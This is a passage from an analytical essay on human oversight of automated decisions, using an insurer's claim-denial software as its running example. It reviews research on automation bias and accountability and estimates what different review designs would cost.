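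The official also gives the city and the software company someone to blame. They can say the score was only advice and she should have overruled it, although they chose the software, set her workload and decided what she could see. So a rule meant to ensure accountability could create a moral crumple zone. Faas and colleagues warn of a related trick, in which designers give overseers a "pseudo-choice" that makes them seem responsible but doesn't let them prevent the harm.

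Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review both before the agency adopts the system. People would still take part in these decisions.

There is good evidence for Green's first argument when people check a stream of machine recommendations, though their performance varies a lot with the task. His second argument is harder to test. The experiments show that human involvement makes people more willing to accept an algorithm, but not that governments have adopted bad systems because of it. The promise of oversight does harm if a city would abandon its risk score without the rule, but if the city would keep using the score with nobody checking it, even a poor reviewer might prevent some mistakes.

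### Someone to answer and someone to appeal to

Holding a human responsible may deter misuse even if reviewers catch few errors. Someone who has to sign a decision risks her reputation, job or licence if it turns out to be indefensible, so she has a reason to refuse, and managers who expect a refusal may not ask. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and Cigna's doctors signed thousands of denials. A signature probably deters misuse only if someone is likely to examine the decision later.

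It also matters who is named as responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that people who deploy an AI agent should have to answer for what it does even if they weren't at fault, because they could have taken precautions beforehand. The argument applies better to the insurer's managers than to the claims reviewer, who neither chose the software nor configured it. If the managers had to answer for wrongful denials, they couldn't shift the blame onto her so easily.

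A human reviewer can give the people affected someone to appeal to. In-Mind cites studies in which people thought a human would be easier to communicate with and perhaps persuade. Persuading her helps only if she has the authority to change the decision. If she does, an appeal avoids some of the problems that Green describes. The patient has told her that something may be wrong and can supply facts the software never had, and she has one disputed case to review instead of sixty an hour. She may be much better at this than at spotting rare errors in a queue, though she can help only the few patients who appeal.

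## Ways to keep overseers responsible and attentive

An insurer that wants its reviewers to catch more wrongful denials can try to make them feel more responsible, get them to put more effort into each file, or make errors easier to find with the same effort. Each remedy mainly does one of these three things, and it helps little if the problem is with another. For example, adding a patient's photograph to the file is meant to make the reviewer feel more responsible, but a reviewer who already worries about her patients won't catch many more errors this way if she has only one minute per file.

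### Showing reviewers whom they affect

The simplest way to reduce an overseer's distance from a patient is to show the patient's photograph on the screen. In the best-known test, in 2008, Yehonatan Turner and his colleagues in Jerusalem added patients' photographs to their CT scans, and the radiologists said the photographs made them feel more empathy. Three months later the researchers showed the same radiologists 81 scans with unexpected abnormalities, without the photographs. This time the radiologists failed to report about 80% of the abnormalities.

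The result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had picked scans on which the radiologists had already found something. If misses are partly random, the radiologists would have missed some of those findings on a second reading anyway. A fairer test would have kept the photographs for half of the scans on the second reading. Photographs also reveal a patient's race and age, which could bias the decision.

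For the claims reviewer, a line describing the patient's symptoms and the doctor's concerns might work better. It would remind her that a person is waiting and give her evidence she needs. She could still stop noticing it after a few weeks.

### Real choices and advance notice

Leaving the overseer a real choice also helps preserve felt responsibility. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, people with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so designers can probably remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility. But Faas and colleagues warn that if an AI left only one suitable action and one unsuitable one, it would be unreasonable to hold the human responsible.

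Ueda and colleagues suggest letting operators keep working the controls of automated equipment even if the machine doesn't fully act on their input. This might keep a pilot ready to take over. But using it to make people feel responsible is close to a trick, because the feeling would no longer depend on how much control they have.

One approach is to tell overseers what the system is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which people supervised a simulated aircraft and received messages about the system's next step. They reasoned that people feel more in control of events they can predict. The messages increased people's sense of control, improved their performance and made them more willing to accept what the system did.

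Later studies found similar results. In *Sense of Agency in Human*, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) report an experiment on self-driving cars in which people's sense of agency was strongest when the car explained both its immediate and longer-term intentions. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* found that explaining a system's decision was associated with a stronger sense of agency, more confidence and better performance.

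Greater acceptance has both benefits and drawbacks in an overseer, whose job is to reject some of what the system does. Advance notice is most useful when the overseer can act on it. If a reviewer's screen warned her that a denial would go out at four o'clock and cancel a scan scheduled for Thursday, she would have time to stop it. If she had no authority to stop it, the same warning might make her feel more in control without giving her any more control.

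Didion and colleagues conclude from their experiments that designers can't rely on an immediate feeling of agency and should get people to reflect on their responsibility. For a reviewer confirming an automated denial, an insurer could replace "approve" with "I have read the file and I deny this scan". The new wording may have a limited effect, since a hurried reviewer could click it just as fast.

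### Having to explain a decision

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They used the same kind of flight simulation as in their earlier experiment with students and a fallible computer aid. Some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards. Depending on their group, they had to answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how quickly they responded or how well they tracked the target with the joystick.

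Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid hadn't announced, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit. People who are held accountable seem to put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. Cigna's monthly scorecard also made doctors accountable, but for the number of cases they cleared.

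*Accountability and Automation Bias* attributed the missed events to poor attention. Jovchevski and colleagues add that students who thought computers made better decisions were more likely to follow wrong instructions, though the link was fairly weak. This helps explain why accountability worked, since people can choose to pay attention more easily than they can change how much they trust a machine.

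The main reason to doubt that accountability helps is the 1998 study of airline pilots, in which an attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps professionals already feel accountable, so an experimenter can't add much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) fits this explanation. It found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their real work, while many of the others used online workers with little reason to check. If this explanation is right, laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much accountability would help a conscientious reviewer.

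Other experiments are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat search with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except when they were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), 40 people worked alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources. This is evidence about cooperation, which could be the wrong response to an agent that is making mistakes.

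No one seems to have published a replication of the 2000 experiment using modern AI. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, comes close. It asks participants to forecast demand for a product, and varies how much they trust an AI tool and whether they are accountable for its errors.

Experiments suggest that people can catch more of an AI's mistakes when they have an incentive to try. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes overreliance partly to incentives that don't reward independent thought, and found that changing those incentives significantly reduced overreliance among 180 people. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that pressure to perform well improved decisions made with AI advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in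 which 450 people solved puzzles with an unreliable assistant. A 20-cent bonus combined with instant feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Because the two were combined, it is unclear which of them helped. Even with both, people still accepted most of the faulty advice.

### Process or outcome

A manager can ask a reviewer to explain how she reached a decision or can check whether it was right. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga asks which kind of scrutiny produces better judgement and whether the answer depends on the task. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking most when people know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know.

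A large experiment complicates the apparent case for holding people accountable for process. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and others reported on more than a thousand people who forecast world events for ten months. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, but the process group shared knowledge more effectively. Combining the two kinds of accountability produced some of the benefits of each.

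The forecasters eventually learned what had happened, but an insurer rarely finds out whether a patient whose scan it refused to cover had a tumour. It could instead ask each reviewer to explain five randomly chosen decisions a month, which might take half an hour. But reviewers might learn to write neat justifications rather than read the files.

Accountability can also make decisions worse. Hall (2015) lists research that links it to more age stereotyping, flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources. People who have to defend a decision may pick whichever one their audience will accept. If a reviewer's manager wants to cut spending, approving the software's denials will usually be easiest to defend. Someone, preferably from outside the manager's department, should therefore question the reviewer about approved denials as often as about overridden ones.

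### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An insurer could hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision, instead of appealing to her conscience. Researchers already use this order to measure how advice changes people's minds. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public classified aircraft, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and in most conditions could revise their answers.

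In 2021 Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested ways to make people think before relying on an AI's advice. The 199 participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These measures reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first made them defer less to the AI, but it may also have made them more attached to their own mistakes.

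If the claims reviewer sees only recommended denials, she knows the software's recommendation before she opens a file. To prevent this, the insurer would have to mix in requests that the software recommended approving, and pay her to read those too.

### Prompts, training and explanations

Simple reminders seem to do almost nothing. In the experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka varied the students' training. She also added the word "Verify" to every instruction the aid gave half of the students, but the added word had no effect.

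| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, with an explanation of the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training didn't help them notice events the aid failed to announce. But explaining how colleagues have gone wrong takes only an hour, and it seems better than telling people to be careful.

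More elaborate prompts are meant to make people think. Jovchevski and colleagues favour "reflection machines", which question a user about her decision, and "defeaters", which give her reasons to doubt the system's advice. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions encouraged more critical thought, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Counter-explanations, which are arguments against the AI's answer, may work better when shown only at moments of high trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that this timing cut overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it made highly trusting users less accurate than they were with no intervention. To use this approach, an insurer would need a way to estimate a reviewer's trust, such as checking whether the reviewer had approved twenty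 denials without opening a file.

Giving people more information about an AI's advice can make them less likely to override it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people with the richest display followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those with the most basic display. But they overrode wrong advice only 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the basic group. They agreed with the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was right in about three-quarters of cases, agreeing more often would still have improved their overall accuracy, so an insurer that measured only accuracy could mistake this for better oversight.

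### Planted errors and shorter shifts

Airports have long planted fake threats to keep screeners alert. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. An insurer could similarly plant incorrect denials among the automated decisions its reviewers check. Reviewers would then see errors more often and get regular feedback.

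In laboratory research in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people got better at finding rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they received feedback. But people who expect more targets also raise more false alarms, which an insurer would have to spend time resolving.

Reviewers may recognise planted cases by their style, learn to catch only the kinds of mistake that get planted, or resent what feels like a trap. The insurer must also make sure that the letters for planted denials never go out.

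Shorter shifts affect attention but not felt responsibility. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in performance. European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes on another task. This limit may be stricter than necessary, since a 2020 experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that professional screeners performed about equally well throughout an hour of screening. Breaks probably matter even less for a claims reviewer, who can reread a file, though they are pleasant and cost fairly little.

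### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If the software can estimate its own uncertainty, the insurer can give people fewer files and more time for each. A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women, whose first results were published in 2023, tested a similar approach. Normally two radiologists read every scan. For half of the women, an AI gave each scan a risk score, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Reading workload fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 244 cancers in this group, compared with 203 in the group that had the usual two readings.

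The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so its sorting may not explain the extra cancers found. At least one person still read every scan, which is much safer than leaving the easy cases to the AI.

Sorting cases by the software's confidence fails when the software assigns high confidence to wrong answers. If it misreads a common form the same way every time, none of those cases will look doubtful. Having someone read a random sample of the high-confidence cases protects against this.

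### Time, overrides and feedback

None of these measures will work if reviewers have no time. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators complied with automation more when their mental workload was higher. A 30-second time limit generally reduced accuracy in another of the puzzle experiments that PsyPost describes, which involved 485 people.

Overriding the software also has to be about as easy as approving its recommendation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An insurer that wants a written reason for each override should ask for one with each approval too. It should also stop counting time spent on overrides against a reviewer's quota, and let her take a disputed case to a clinician whose budget doesn't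 depend on the decision.

Protecting reviewers who override the system has a drawback, because some overrides are mistaken and managers still need to deal with a reviewer who is often wrong. They can judge her on whether the file supported her reasons, which is fairer than counting how often she disagreed with the system.

Feedback could correct a reviewer's belief that the software never makes mistakes, but few patients appeal, so the insurer would have to look for errors itself. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* recommends quarterly meetings about cases the AI got wrong, and regular work without the AI, such as one day a month. Both suggestions are sensible but untested. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) suggests that late feedback can also mislead, so the meetings should include the original file and what the reviewer saw at the time.

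### A second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of an insurer's wrongful denials. If a second reviewer is equally good and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 37%, together they catch about 60%, the same as one reviewer working alone, and the insurer pays for both.

In Skitka's experiment, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, so people may put in less effort when they share the task. They may also feel less responsible alongside a human colleague than alongside software, since Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took less of the blame when they worked with a person than with an AI.

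When two people review the same case, the second should not see the first one's decision, and neither should know which cases will get a second reading. Both may still miss the same errors if the file is misleading. A second reading is most useful for expensive or irreversible decisions, and for checking how often reviewers disagree.

### What this would cost one team

Suppose the insurer's software recommends 600 denials a day and 12 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each spend five hours a day on cases and clear 60 an hour. Reading a file takes four minutes, so they can read at most 150 of the 600. If they catch 60% of the errors in the files they read, they stop no more than 1.8 wrongful denials a day on average.

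The insurer now allows five minutes per case, four to read the file and one to note which part of it supports the decision. It plants 12 errors a day, gives 60 randomly chosen cases a second, independent reading, and allows ten extra minutes for each of about 30 disagreements with the software. The total is:

(600 + 12 + 60) × 5 + 30 × 10 = 3,660 minutes

That is 61 hours of casework and requires 13 reviewers, or 14 if a tenth of them are usually away. A plan that takes less time is to read the 200 denials about which the software is least certain and a random 40 of the other 400, with the same 12 planted errors, 20 disagreements and no second readings. This example assumes that nine of the 12 real errors are among the 200 uncertain cases.

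| | Current team | Every file | Uncertain files and a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of casework a day | 10 | 61 | 24.3 |
| Reviewers | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Wrongful denials caught, out of 12 | At most 1.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

Reading every file requires 11 more reviewers and catches at least 5.4 more errors a day. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, each extra error caught costs about $815, which is cheap if a wrongful denial does $5,000 of harm. The second readings would catch only one or two more errors a week, so their main use is to show where reviewers disagree.

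The cheaper plan looks like much better value, but that depends on the guess about where the errors are. If nine of the 12 errors were among the confident cases, the five reviewers would catch only 2.3 a day. The random sample should reveal this, because the reviewers would find about 11 errors a month in it instead of three or four. Under this plan, 360 denials a day would also go out unread, which some laws forbid.

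The planted errors would give a much more precise catch rate for the team than for any one reviewer. In 20 working days the team would see 240 of them. If it caught 144, the 95% Wilson interval for its catch rate would be 54–66%. Each reviewer would see only about 18, and if she caught 11, her interval would be 39–80%, so ranking reviewers on a month's results would mostly reward luck.

### Responsibility without control

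Several of these measures could hurt reviewers if the insurer introduced them alone. If it added patients' photographs and monthly interviews but kept the quota of sixty cases an hour, a reviewer would feel worse about denials she still had no time to check. Drone crew members can carry guilt for years over harm they could hardly have prevented, and it would be cruel to deliberately cause such guilt in reviewers who can't act on it.

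Holding overseers responsible for AI decisions they don't understand may not be good for business either. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* describes a bank whose officers couldn't properly explain the AI decisions they had to answer for. Customers noticed the officers' confusion when they asked follow-up questions, and some moved to a competitor.

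The insurer should therefore give reviewers time, files and authority before it tries to make them feel more responsible. It should also tell them what they will be held accountable for. It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable for ignoring a letter she had time to read, but not for an error that nothing in the file revealed or for the software's overall error rate. Whoever chose the software and decided how many people would check it is responsible for those.

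Even well-designed oversight is tiring. Planted errors, written reasons and interviews all remind the reviewer that someone is watching her, and reviewing only doubtful cases could be exhausting. The insurer should drop any measure that doesn't improve the catch rate within a few months, because each measure takes time away from reading files.

### When to remove the human step

Sometimes the reviewer adds nothing. Faas and colleagues raise this possibility because their participants performed better only when the AI left them no meaningful choice, and they question whether the law should require an overseer in such a system. If the insurer's 13 reviewers had enough time and still caught only 5% of errors, they would stop 0.6 wrongful denials a day at a cost of about $8,700 each. The insurer would do more good by spending that money on better software or an easier appeals process, and removing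 the reviewers would also stop giving people the false impression that someone was checking.

The argument is easiest to accept when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. If the software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer mostly loses money, so it could reasonably let approvals go through automatically and have its reviewers check only denials.

One objection is that a poor catch rate may reflect poor working conditions. An insurer could give its reviewers too little time, show that they catch nothing and then use the result to dismiss them. The insurer should have to test them under reasonable conditions first.

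Planted errors also resemble mistakes somebody has already thought of. Reviewers with a low average catch rate could still be valuable, because one of them might be the first to notice an unexpected problem, such as an update that makes the software misread every letter from one hospital. But regular audits of random files could find the same problem with far fewer people, and perhaps sooner.

A human reviewer's authority to refuse is the hardest thing to replace, since software will apply whatever rule a manager sets. An insurer that removes its reviewers should name a senior person who must answer for the denials, and it should give patients a quick way to reach someone who can reverse them.
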